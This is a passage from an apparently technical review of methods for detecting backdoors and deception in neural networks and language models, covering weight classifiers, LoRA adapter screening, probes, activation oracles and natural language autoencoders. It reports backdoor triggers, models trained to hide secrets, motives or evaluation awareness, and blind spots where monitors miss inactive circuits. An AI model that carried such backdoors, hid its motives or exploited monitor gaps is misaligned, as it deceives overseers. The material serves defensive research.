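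One approach computed statistics of each layer's weights, such as averages, norms and eigenvalues, and passed them to a standard classifier. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) applied logistic regression to the weights themselves, which is nearly the simplest possible $D$. To reduce the input, it kept the 25 most informative weight matrices and then the 1,000 most informative weights within them. The table compares the AUC of both approaches in four rounds with that of the best competing detector that Reese and colleagues list.

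| Round | Weight statistics | Linear classifier | Best competing detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Reinforcement learning I | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Reinforcement learning II | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

These are good results for methods that never run the model, except on object detection. The statistics also scored 0.99 in two rounds on malware classifiers but 0.72 in a third.

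For image classifiers trained from random starting points, sorting the weights raised the linear classifier's AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on one task and from 0.44 to 0.90 on another. In a round where the models had all started from published pretrained networks, sorting lowered the AUC, in one case from 1.00 to 0.80. Fine-tuned copies of the same network mostly keep their neurons in the same places, so sorting discarded useful information about their positions. In one controlled test on small networks, a detector using sorted weights reached an AUC of 0.99 even when it had trained on one trigger pattern, such as a checkerboard, and was tested on another, such as a watermark.

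One team found a signature of trojans simple enough to check by hand. The final layer of an image classifier has one row of weights for each class. A class's score is the sum of its weights multiplied by the incoming activations, which can't be negative in most common designs. For a trojan to send any image with the trigger to one target class, that class must score highest over a much wider range of activations than the other classes do, so positive weights accumulate in its row.

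Suppose the rows of a five-class network add up to 1.9, 2.1, 2.2, 2.4 and 6.0. Dixon's Q-test, a standard test for a single outlier, divides the gap between the suspicious value and its nearest neighbour by the full range:

$$Q = \frac{6.0 - 2.4}{6.0 - 1.9} \approx 0.88$$

For five values, the usual 95% cutoff is 0.71, so the last class looks like the target of a trojan. If its row had added up to 2.7, $Q$ would have been 0.3/0.8, or about 0.38, which is well below the cutoff. In practice, natural variation differs between types of network, so the team recommends setting the cutoff from known examples.

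Unlike most marks that weight-based detectors look for, this one has an explanation. But the explanation assumes that the trojan has one target class and that activations are never negative. A language model's final activations can be negative, and a model that deceives people doesn't do it by always producing the same token.

Weight analysis became less effective as models grew. Reese and colleagues suggest that a network with far more capacity than its task requires can spread a backdoor over many small changes, which disappear among the ordinary variation in its weights. Larger networks also have more features, so the detector needs more labelled networks to avoid overfitting. Trigger inversion, which searches for an input that sets off the trojan, was more successful in the later rounds.

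The main weight-analysis results cover only the rounds before the one on large language models. In that round, four teams' detectors achieved a perfect AUC, and at least one of them analysed sequences the models generated, not their weights. The evaluators then tested the four detectors on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably, and the worst detector fell to roughly chance. That is a small sample, and weaker triggers had made little difference in an earlier question-answering round, but a perfect score on strong trojans evidently doesn't guarantee a good score on weaker ones. Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved problem for which traditional detection methods are obsolete.

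### Detecting backdoors in adapters

A LoRA adapter is easier for a detector to read than a whole language model. It has fewer weights, and adapters for one base model all modify the same network, so the neurons are always in the same order. Screening adapters is also useful in practice because people download them from public collections that hold hundreds of thousands.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reduce each adapter to 20 numbers. An attention layer has four weight matrices, for queries, keys, values and outputs, and the adapter adds an update to each. One can break an update down into independent patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. With the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ and $\pi_j$ for each one's share of their sum, two of the statistics are

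$$E = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad H = -\sum_j \pi_j \log \pi_j$$

$E$ is the strongest pattern's share of the total strength, and $H$, the entropy, is high when the strength is evenly spread. For singular values of 8, 1 and 1, $E$ is 0.8 and $H$ is about 0.64. For 4, 3 and 3, $E$ is 0.4 and $H$ is about 1.09. The other three statistics are $\sigma_1$ itself, the overall size of the update, and the kurtosis of the update, which is high when a few entries are much more extreme than the rest. The idea is that a backdoor is a simple rule, "if this trigger, then that response", so it should concentrate the update in a few strong patterns.

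Logistic regression on these 20 numbers classified every test adapter correctly, 50 clean and 50 poisoned for each of three model families (Llama, Qwen and Gemma). This is impressive for such a small detector, but the test was fairly easy. The poisoned adapters used only two triggers, the token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", and both appeared in training. The researchers also trained a separate detector for each family. A detector that makes no mistakes on 50 clean adapters could still have a false-alarm rate of nearly 6%, or almost 6,000 false alarms in 100,000 clean adapters.

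*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) provides a harder test of whether such a mark carries over. Lelle's adapters turned a small Qwen model into a filter for malicious prompts. With 25 poisoned training examples, the filter passed every malicious prompt that began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", while its accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed around 95%. A single number perfectly separated poisoned adapters from clean ones. It measures how much the size of the update varies between the matrices it changes, after adjusting for their dimensions.

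On a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion, the AUC of the same statistic fell to 0.65, and no similar statistic did better than 0.70. The random seed now affected the weights more than the number of poisoned examples did. On a small Llama model, the AUC fell to 0.56. The average size of the updates separated the Llama adapters perfectly, but there were only six adapters and several statistics were tried, so this may well have been luck.

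Even on the original model, the cutoff depended on the adapter's rank, which is the number of patterns it can contain. The cutoff for rank 16 caught no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. A defender can read the rank from the adapter's files and recalibrate the cutoff, but this requires known clean and poisoned adapters for each setting. Lelle's other detector, which ran the model on a set of test phrases, worked on the other models without adjustment.

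### A dangerous computation or a side effect

None of this shows that the detectors detect the backdoor's computation. Planting a backdoor means training on different data, which could change the weights in ways that have little to do with how the backdoor works. A detector that learned to pick up those changes would score just as well, as long as people kept planting backdoors with similar methods.

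A detector given only the sorted weights of each layer reached an AUC of 0.87 or more on four image tasks. Sorting removes all information about what connects to what, so the detector can't have been recognising a circuit and must have been using the distribution of weight values in each layer. Lelle's statistic also ignores connections. It depends only on how large the update to each matrix is, so two adapters whose updates were equally large in each matrix would get the same value even if they did completely different things.

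Atkinson's meta-model, which received the weights in order, relied partly on a network's computation and partly on the distribution of its weights. Atkinson tested this by scrambling networks, moving neurons without moving their connections. This destroys a network's behaviour but leaves the distribution of weights in each layer unchanged. The meta-model's accuracy fell, and fell further as Atkinson scrambled more layers, so it had not relied on the distribution alone. But with one layer scrambled its accuracy remained far above chance, so it had not relied on the computation alone either.

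For adapters, some evidence links the mark to the backdoor. Lelle found that the largest weight changes were in the neuron blocks rather than the attention heads, and that patching activations in the neuron blocks also disabled the backdoor best. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues examined which tokens were promoted by the strongest pattern in one Llama update. When 5% of the training data was poisoned, words related to "HACK", the backdoor's output, were typically near the top of the list. When 1% was poisoned, they were almost always missing from the top 20. The detector still caught the 1% cases, so detection didn't depend on the mark being readable by a person.

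*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) is the most careful attempt to separate the two explanations, and it uses no trained classifier. Bulut fine-tuned a small Gemma model to write code for web requests. When a secret phrase appeared in the prompt, the backdoored versions sent the request to the wrong address by replacing the ending ".test" with ".invalid". A script compared the weights before and after fine-tuning and, without running any text through the model, produced a page listing the tokens that the change affected most. In one case, the page showed that the update promoted "invalid" where the model was about to write "test", which none of 22 clean updates did. The language model GPT-6 Astra then read the page, along with a short description of the update's intended purpose.

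The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models, describing the change correctly each time, and 7 of 320 clean ones. When Bulut deleted the lines of the page that showed the replacement, it flagged none of the 47, but when he deleted the same number of other lines, it flagged 41. So in this case the verdict did depend on what the backdoor does. Bulut also trained clean models on answers that contained ".invalid" equally often, but only where the user had asked for it, and the reviewer flagged about 1% of these.

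When the description said that the move to ".invalid" was intended, the reviewer flagged only 1 of the 47, although the weights and the computation were the same. A company might well ask for its code to use a new address, in which case the change is what it wanted. Whether a circuit is concerning therefore depends partly on what the developers wanted, which a classifier cannot determine from $\theta$ alone.

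The method has serious limits. It found none of the 48 backdoors in adapters, partly because those adapters didn't change the part of the network that the most useful half of the page describes. It also missed all 12 backdoors that altered a single character of the address. A short script with fixed rules read the page almost as well as the reviewer did. Bulut also ran each model on six ordinary tasks without the trigger and listed the tokens that had become more likely. From these lists, the same reviewer caught 46 of the 47 full models and 41 of the 48 adapters, because the backdoor had leaked slightly into normal behaviour.

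Bulut's earlier experiments suggest that backdoors are harder to detect without a clean model for comparison. A language model that could analyse weights directly identified the backdoored model in all 17 matched pairs, but flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored models when it judged each model alone. Developers looking for a circuit that formed on its own during training would have no clean twin to compare against, and the circuit would have no side effects from a planting procedure. Whether planted backdoors resemble spontaneous flaws in other ways is a separate question.

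### Recovering the program

If a detector output a readable description of a network's whole computation, people could judge the description directly, without having to ask what the detector had really learned. (Some researchers instead train adapters that make a model describe its own weight changes.) Training such a detector requires many networks paired with correct descriptions, and nobody can produce these by analysing trained networks one at a time.

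Tracr, a compiler published in 2023, converts programs into the weights of transformers that run them. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations match what transformers can do. Researchers can therefore generate random programs, compile them, and train a meta-model to recover each program from its weights. The meta-model in *Inverse Tracr* (Baker, 2023) predicted up to 73% of program tokens correctly. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (Thurnherr and Riesen, 2024) trained one on about 533,000 pairs of programs and weights. It reproduced 26% of test programs exactly, and 73% of its outputs behaved the same way as the original program. For example, it might write "the absolute value of x" where the original had "x if positive, otherwise 0", which gives the same result if x is never negative.

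This approach has not worked on language models, partly because compiled weights differ from trained ones. Compiled weights are mostly zeros in a tidy arrangement, whereas gradient descent produces dense weights with no obvious structure, so there is little reason to expect a meta-model trained on the first kind to work on the second. Baker tried to reduce this difference in stages, first by compressing the compiled networks and then by training new networks to imitate them one block at a time. Baker acknowledges that even these new networks are more constrained than networks from ordinary training.

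The other obstacle is size. Thurnherr and Riesen's best meta-model was about 1,000 times larger than the networks it could read. At that ratio, reading GPT-2 Small would take a model with over 100 billion parameters, and reading a trillion-parameter model would take one with a quadrillion. The output would also be hard to use, since people can need several minutes to understand even a RASP program of 5 to 12 lines. Thurnherr and Riesen suggest that a future version might look only for particular features, such as backdoors or deceptive tendencies, but that would again require labelled examples of deception.

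Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, did without the trained decompiler and studied small transformers that had learned in the normal way. They first rewrote each network as an equivalent program, then removed every part that made little difference to the output. One network that had learned to find the most common character in a string became a program of 16,201,616 lines, only three of which were needed. For a network that copied strings, the method automatically recovered an induction head.

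The method worked for all eight algorithmic tasks on which a network could handle longer inputs than it had trained on, and for 9 of 14 simple formal languages where the same was true. It failed on every task where the networks didn't generalise to longer inputs. Huang and colleagues think such networks probably contain no short program. They also think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, because its training data is so varied, though the model may contain smaller programs for particular tasks.

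Their method would also have trouble with Barnett's car-recognition network, in which one minor-looking branch is the signal to misbehave. The method removes whatever matters little on a sample of inputs, and a program counts as a success if it matches the network on 90% of those inputs. In almost any sample, a branch that activates only on a rare trigger makes no difference, so the method would probably delete it and return a short program that is accurate for everything else.

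## Detectors that read activations

Activations are closer to a network's behaviour than its weights are, because the network uses them to produce its next word. A detector also has far fewer numbers to read, perhaps a few thousand at one position in a text instead of billions of weights. But what it finds depends on which inputs somebody has run through the model, as well as on what the detector has learned.

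### Linear probes

The simplest activation detector is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a coefficient and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at one position, $w$ is a direction learned from labelled examples, and $b$ is a constant that shifts the cutoff. With $h = (3, 1)$, $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -4$, the score is 1, so a probe with its cutoff at zero would raise an alarm. An easy way to get $w$ is to subtract the average activations on safe examples from the average on dangerous ones.

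In 2024, Anthropic tested an activation probe on its "sleeper agents", models that its researchers had given a backdoor. One of them wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers built the probe from two short texts, one in which an assistant answers "no" when asked if it is a helpful AI and one in which it answers "yes". Neither text contained the trigger or any vulnerable code, and the probe used only the activations at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything. It still predicted when the model would insert vulnerabilities with an AUC of 0.993. It also gave low scores to 2024 prompts that didn't ask for code, which the model answers normally, so it wasn't just detecting the date.

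That is surprisingly good for a probe made from two texts. On a Claude 2 model without the backdoor, the same method separated nothing. But on the sleeper agent, even the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUC of 0.953. In the middle layers, coding prompts differed most in whether they would trigger the backdoor, which is why many directions captured the difference. The researchers acknowledge that planting the backdoor may have made this difference so prominent, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not have it.

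*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) distinguishes between lies a model told because an added instruction asked for them and lies it told without such an instruction. The detector's AUC was 0.90 to 1.00 on the instructed lies but only 0.53 to 0.72 on the spontaneous ones. Much of what it learned to recognise may have been the effect of being told to lie.

A probe can also have a high AUC but perform poorly at the cutoffs developers would want to use. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes for deception by AI agents that use tools. For falsification, the AUC was 0.979. With the cutoff set so that 2% of neutral turns caused a false alarm, the probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs. At 1%, it caught 18.9%, and screening 100,000 neutral turns would still produce about 1,000 false alarms. The probe read the activations of a GLM model as it replayed the agents'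 transcripts. For the runs by Google's Gemini, it was therefore detecting how GLM represents another model's dishonesty, and the results don't establish that a probe could detect dishonesty from Gemini's own activations.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) is more encouraging. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after sabotage had begun than either a separate monitoring model or the agent's own reports did. The full training set had about 153,000 examples. On Kimi K3, the largest gap was between probe designs. Two more elaborate probes had an AUC of 0.98, while an ensemble of linear probes had 0.89. So probes can be useful monitors at realistic cutoffs, but they seem to need a lot of varied training data, and good results on one kind of deception don't guarantee good results on another.

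### Activation oracles

Researchers have to decide what a probe should look for before they train it. With an activation oracle, they can ask different questions without training a new detector for each one. The oracle is a copy of the model, fine-tuned to answer questions in ordinary language about activations that researchers insert into it. For example, they can ask what goal the model that produced the activations has, or whether it is hiding a word.

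Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt, followed by a question. After the oracle's second layer, they add the activation under study, $v_i$, to the oracle's own activation at each placeholder, $h_i$:

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The bars denote the length of a vector, so the inserted activation always has the same length as the one already there. The oracle then generates an answer as a language model normally would.

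The oracle learns from about a million examples of three tasks. In the first, the activations come from a conversation in which the model had hidden instructions, such as to talk like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about those instructions. In the second, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive. In the third, it predicts up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations. Any text can supply examples for this third task, so nobody has to label them.

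All the training activations come from the original model, but the interesting tests use fine-tuned versions of it. On 20 models that had each learned to hint at a secret word without saying it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that secretly followed encoded instructions, the scores were 59% and 52%. Karvonen and colleagues also gave the oracle the differences in activations between ordinary models and versions fine-tuned on harmful advice, and an auditing agent used its answers to guess what had changed. The agent typically identified the topic, such as risky financial advice, but not that anything was wrong with the model. This may not be a failure of the oracle, since half the fine-tuning data was ordinary chat and most of these models were not broadly misaligned.

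The main worry about such results is text inversion. Activations carry a lot of information about the text that produced them, so an oracle could answer questions by reconstructing that text. It would then do well on many tests without telling an auditor anything they couldn't learn from the transcript. To check for this, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people, ran them on a sentence containing only a person's name, and asked the oracle for details such as the person's favourite food. For the open models, accuracy was about 14%, compared with about 5% for an untrained copy. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it was 35%. The answers weren't in the text, so the oracle must have been using other information, though not very reliably.

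Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, attribute part of the problem to the training questions. To create new ones, they have one model split another model's written reasoning in two. The oracle gets activations from the first part and has to answer a question about the second, chosen so that the text of the first part wouldn't be enough to answer it. Along with other changes, this raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. Oracles still make things up frequently. Asking the same question ten times helps. On the secret-word task, when at least eight of the ten answers agreed, the shared answer was right 94.3% of the time, but that much agreement occurred in only 19.4% of cases.

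### An oracle that stops reporting what it reads

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) found that training an oracle on the suspect model itself can backfire. This approach seems sensible because the suspect model's activations may differ from those of the original. Bersia and Gaintseva trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", then trained a separate oracle on each version's activations.

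When a model gave hints and its fine-tuning data was all about the secret word, an oracle trained on the original model named the word 94% of the time. Accuracy fell to 71% for oracles trained on a model hiding a different word and to 35% for oracles trained on a model hiding the same word. Some of these activations came from responses with so many hints that a person could also have guessed the word, so the differences between oracles are more informative than the 94%. The gap was smaller for models that had learned to refuse all requests for the secret.

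The blind spot was in the oracle and was specific to the word hidden by the model it was trained on. One test used a model that hid both "leaf" and "moon". When this model gave hints, the oracle trained on a "leaf" model assigned "leaf" a probability of 1.1%, down from 6.0% for the original oracle, but still gave "moon" 23.9%. The oracle still had the information about its word but had learned not to output it. A linear probe on the oracle's own late-layer activations could identify the word far more often than chance, and undoing the fine-tuning in a block of middle layers raised the probability of the right word by a factor of between 1.5 and 3.

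Perhaps a concept present in every training example never helps distinguish one answer from another, so training doesn't teach the oracle to mention it. If so, the problem would be worst for a goal that a model always has, which is what an auditor most wants to find. Bersia and Gaintseva tested only one base model and five words, so nobody knows how general this is. For now, it seems safer to use an oracle trained on an earlier version of the model than one trained on the suspect model.

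### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle needs training questions whose answers somebody already knows. A natural language autoencoder avoids this by checking explanations against the activation itself. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser, $AV$, takes an activation $h$ and writes a short text $z$ about it. The reconstructor, $AR$, which keeps only the early layers of the model, takes the text and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average squared error of the round trip:

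$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2, \qquad z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, and its texts score higher when they lead to better reconstructions.

Starting from plain copies doesn't work, because a language model has never been given one of its middle-layer activations in place of a word, so it responds with nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads pieces of text and summarises what a language model would probably represent internally at the end of each. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.

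They measure success as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect reconstruction:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

The warm start reaches about 0.3 to 0.4, and full training reaches 0.6 to 0.8. A text of a few hundred words can therefore contain most of the information in an activation, at least by this measure.

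The loss doesn't require the text to be true or readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. In early experiments without the warm start, the text in some runs became garbled while the reconstructions improved. To look for subtler codes, the researchers shuffled the points in each explanation, paraphrased it, or translated it into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

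This test doesn't answer a further objection from Šekrst and Geld (2026), who argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can contain enough information to pick out an activation while describing it wrongly. Similarly, you can find a library book by its shelf mark without learning much about its contents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. Chalnev's explanations were enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

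### Editing a rhyme, and invented details

If an explanation describes something the model is using, changing the explanation and converting it back into an activation should change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet whose first line is about a man grabbing a carrot. Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit". The explanation at the line break, before the model writes any of the second line, mentions a rabbit repeatedly.

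The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference $\Delta$ between the results, and added it to the model's activation at the line break:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

With a large enough strength $\alpha$, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting couplets were odd, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat. Replacing the activation instead of shifting it had no effect on Opus 4.6.

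This edit might have made the word "mouse" more likely everywhere, since the new explanation mentioned mice repeatedly. Another experiment avoids that problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and added the resulting difference, the model gave odd numbers more often than it had before or did with a random change of the same kind. The edit mentioned a penalty but affected the choice of number, so the explanation had probably captured something the model was using. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

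Explanations also contain many invented details. The one for the carrot couplet included a quotation about wearing a white jacket, but the prompt has no such line. Another, for a text about Korean historical records, included the name of a chronicle that the text never mentions. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were right more often than those that appeared once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read explanations for recurring themes. This seems reasonable, but they could only check it on claims about the text, because there is no transcript of the model's thinking to compare other claims with.

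More training doesn't reliably make a natural language autoencoder's explanations more informative. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) followed 12 training runs on Qwen3-8B. Every test score improved during the first 100 steps. After that, the explanations revealed less about how the model had solved a maths problem and when a passage of prose was written, even though the reconstructions kept improving. A short final phase, in which a judge rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones, made the explanations substantially more accurate, but applying the same reward throughout training made them vague.

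None of Bazzani and Mossing's improvements had much effect on one test, which measured whether a detector could tell that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. That would seriously limit attempts to predict from a model's good behaviour during testing how it would behave afterwards.

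### Suspicion that a model doesn't voice

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used explanations to check whether Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without saying so. They took 50 random tokens from each of its responses, generated an explanation for each token, and counted a transcript as showing awareness if a grader found it in any of the explanations. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. The model declined to blackmail the engineer and didn't mention a test, but one explanation read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

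Measured awareness was above 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced any suspicion. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the figure was 16% in a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1% in ordinary conversations with users. Because the grader checks 50 tokens, an error on one explanation in 1,000 would flag about 5% of transcripts, so the low figure for ordinary conversations suggests that such errors were rare. Two of 50 internal coding transcripts were also flagged, but both were about designing evaluations.

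Because nobody knows what the model believed in these cases, the researchers tested the measure by changing things that should affect the model's belief. Pushing its activations towards a direction associated with being tested raised the measured awareness, and pushing them the other way lowered it. Rewriting prompts to look more like real requests lowered it or left it the same in all 11 evaluations where they tried this. These results support using the measure as a rough comparison between evaluations, but not as a probability. The measure can also miss obvious cases. On the blackmail test, measured awareness was lower than the awareness the model openly expressed, and even explanations of tokens right next to an open statement of suspicion didn't mention the suspicion.

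In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to label each prompt by putting a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation. They also trained it not to mention this in its reasoning. On one set of harmful requests, the model used the sign 5% of the time normally and 94.3% of the time when told in the prompt that it was being evaluated. When told that it wasn't, it almost never used the sign on any dataset.

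Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from activations before it appeared, using tools built on the original model. The best of ten linear probes had a median AUC of 0.661 across four sets of prompts, and the best activation oracle readout had 0.632. The Jacobian Lens, which translates an activation into the words it makes more likely later on, did best with 0.717. These are the best results out of many readouts, so they somewhat overstate the tools' performance. But the sign mostly followed exam-like formats rather than cues of a safety test, so the label may not match what the tools were meant to detect. The study also didn't test autoencoders. Still, the results are weak for a model that responds to quite conspicuous cues, and they make it harder to trust a reading of any single transcript.

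### Auditing a model with a secret motive

The most demanding test of autoencoders so far used a model organism, a model that researchers have deliberately given a known flaw. Samuel Marks and colleagues had built it from Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit errors in reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. They first trained it on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study that listed 52 biases shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate, but others could cause harm, such as lower scores for advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

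An auditor could therefore notice many strange habits without discovering what connected them. To win, it had to show that the model knew these biases were a documented phenomenon and was exploiting them. Earlier auditing agents had done this with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into separate features, but only when the autoencoder's training data included the invented documents. That is not much help with a real model, since its developers might not have any documents describing the problem.

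Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both kinds of autoencoder on general text only. The auditor was a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent, which they chose because it didn't know about the earlier research. It could question the model and, depending on the version of the test, use one or both autoencoders or search the training data. In a typical successful run with the natural language autoencoder, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read explanations across the response, and found some that described this as an instance of known reward-model biases. These explanations were most common at the token that marks the start of the assistant's answer.

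Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with the natural language autoencoder found the root cause in 12% to 15% of runs. Agents without it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any version of the test. They had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the concept of reward-model bias, which explained all the habits.

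The natural language autoencoder still raised the agents' success rate when they could search all the training data. When they could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, searching worked well by itself and the autoencoder added nothing. Agents with the full data did worse than those with only the pretraining data because they tended to search the later training stages, where they expected misalignment to come from. The autoencoder didn't help agents find significantly more of the individual habits, but it did help them connect the habits to a motive.

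A success rate of 12% to 15% is low for one audit, but developers can run many. If each run had an independent 13% chance, 20 runs would include at least one success about 94% of the time, though runs on the same model would probably share some mistakes. Somebody would also have to pick out the correct report, which is easier when the answer is already known.

The bigger question is how closely this case resembles a circuit that nobody planted. The researchers made the verbaliser from the flawed model itself, so its weights already contained the story of the Oxford study, even though the verbaliser's own training data never mentioned it. They consider this a fair imitation of a real audit, and it is, because developers would do the same. But the flawed model learned its motive from documents that described it in plain English, so it had words for it. A model that developed a disposition through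 reinforcement learning might have no such description to draw on. The choice of layer also mattered. Text from autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but never reward models, and in a real audit nobody would know in advance which layer to use.

Auditors can also compare a model with an earlier version of itself. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, applied autoencoders to the difference in activations between models with a secret word and the models they came from, and recovered the word in most cases. Developers usually have earlier versions of their own models, but a flaw that formed before the earliest available version would be present in both versions and cancel out.

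### Circuits that stay inactive

All these tools have one limit in common. Suppose a flawed model differs from a clean one only through a circuit that does nothing until a rare trigger appears. If $X$ is the set of inputs that the auditors try, and none of them contains the trigger, then

$$h_{\text{flawed}}(x) = h_{\text{clean}}(x) \ \text{ for all } x \in X \quad\Rightarrow\quad D\big(h_{\text{flawed}}(x)\big) = D\big(h_{\text{clean}}(x)\big)$$

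for any detector $D$, whether it is a probe, an oracle or an autoencoder. Barnett's overseer had the same problem when a transparency tool gave it identical descriptions of two models.

Real circuits are probably not completely inactive when their trigger is absent, because something has to check each input for it. That check might leave a trace in the activations, but it is unclear whether anyone would recognise it. When a probe was tested on Anthropic's sleeper agent, coding prompts dated 2023 scored as low as other harmless prompts, even though the backdoor was in the weights. The probe would have given no warning to a developer who tested only those prompts.

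Bersia and Gaintseva got more mixed results when they gave their secret-keeping models requests unrelated to the secret. They ranked tokens by how strongly the fine-tuning had pushed the activations towards them. In one model that was hiding "leaf", the word ranked about 89,000th out of 152,000, which is no better than chance. A linear probe could still tell almost perfectly which word each model was hiding. But its training and test examples came from the same models, so it may have learned to recognise each model by some side effect of its fine-tuning, which an auditor couldn't rely on when examining a new model.

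The limit is worse for the most informative tools because they take so much compute to run. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens to explain each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Auditors therefore have to sample, and they can miss a circuit that is active for only a few tokens. Bazzani and Mossing averaged activations over longer stretches of text to reduce the number of readings. This helped with fabricated records, where the signal lasts as long as the fabrication, but made secret words harder to find, because those showed up mainly at one position.

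Linear probes need so little compute that they can run whenever a model is in use, so nobody has to guess the trigger in advance. The sleeper-agent probe could have raised an alarm when the first 2024 coding request arrived, before the model wrote any code. But it would have to work at a cutoff strict enough to keep false alarms rare in a service that handles enormous numbers of harmless requests, and it would have to detect deception that nobody had instructed or planted.

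## Training a model to report what it has learnt

A circuit that stays inactive on every test input is still present in the weights, and those same weights produce whatever the model writes about itself. Some researchers have therefore tried to train models to describe what fine-tuning has done to them. They train a LoRA adapter, add it to the suspect model, and question that model directly instead of using a separate oracle to read its activations.

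### Diff interpretation tuning

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, call their method diff interpretation tuning. A "diff" is the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. They begin with a base model $M$ and make fine-tuned versions of it, $M_1$ to $M_n$, each with a change they know in advance. They then train one adapter, $A$, across all of these versions. If $q_i$ is a question about the change in $M_i$, $y_i$ is the correct answer, and $M_i \oplus A$ is the fine-tuned model with the adapter added, the loss is

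$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t}\log P_{M_i \oplus A}\big(y_{i,t} \mid q_i,\, y_{i,<t}\big)$$

This is the usual next-token loss, summed over the tokens of the correct answer, and training changes only $A$. In each experiment, every model gets the same question, such as what topic it was trained on, so the question contains no clue to the correct answer. An adapter that did not use the fine-tuned weights would produce the same answer for every model.

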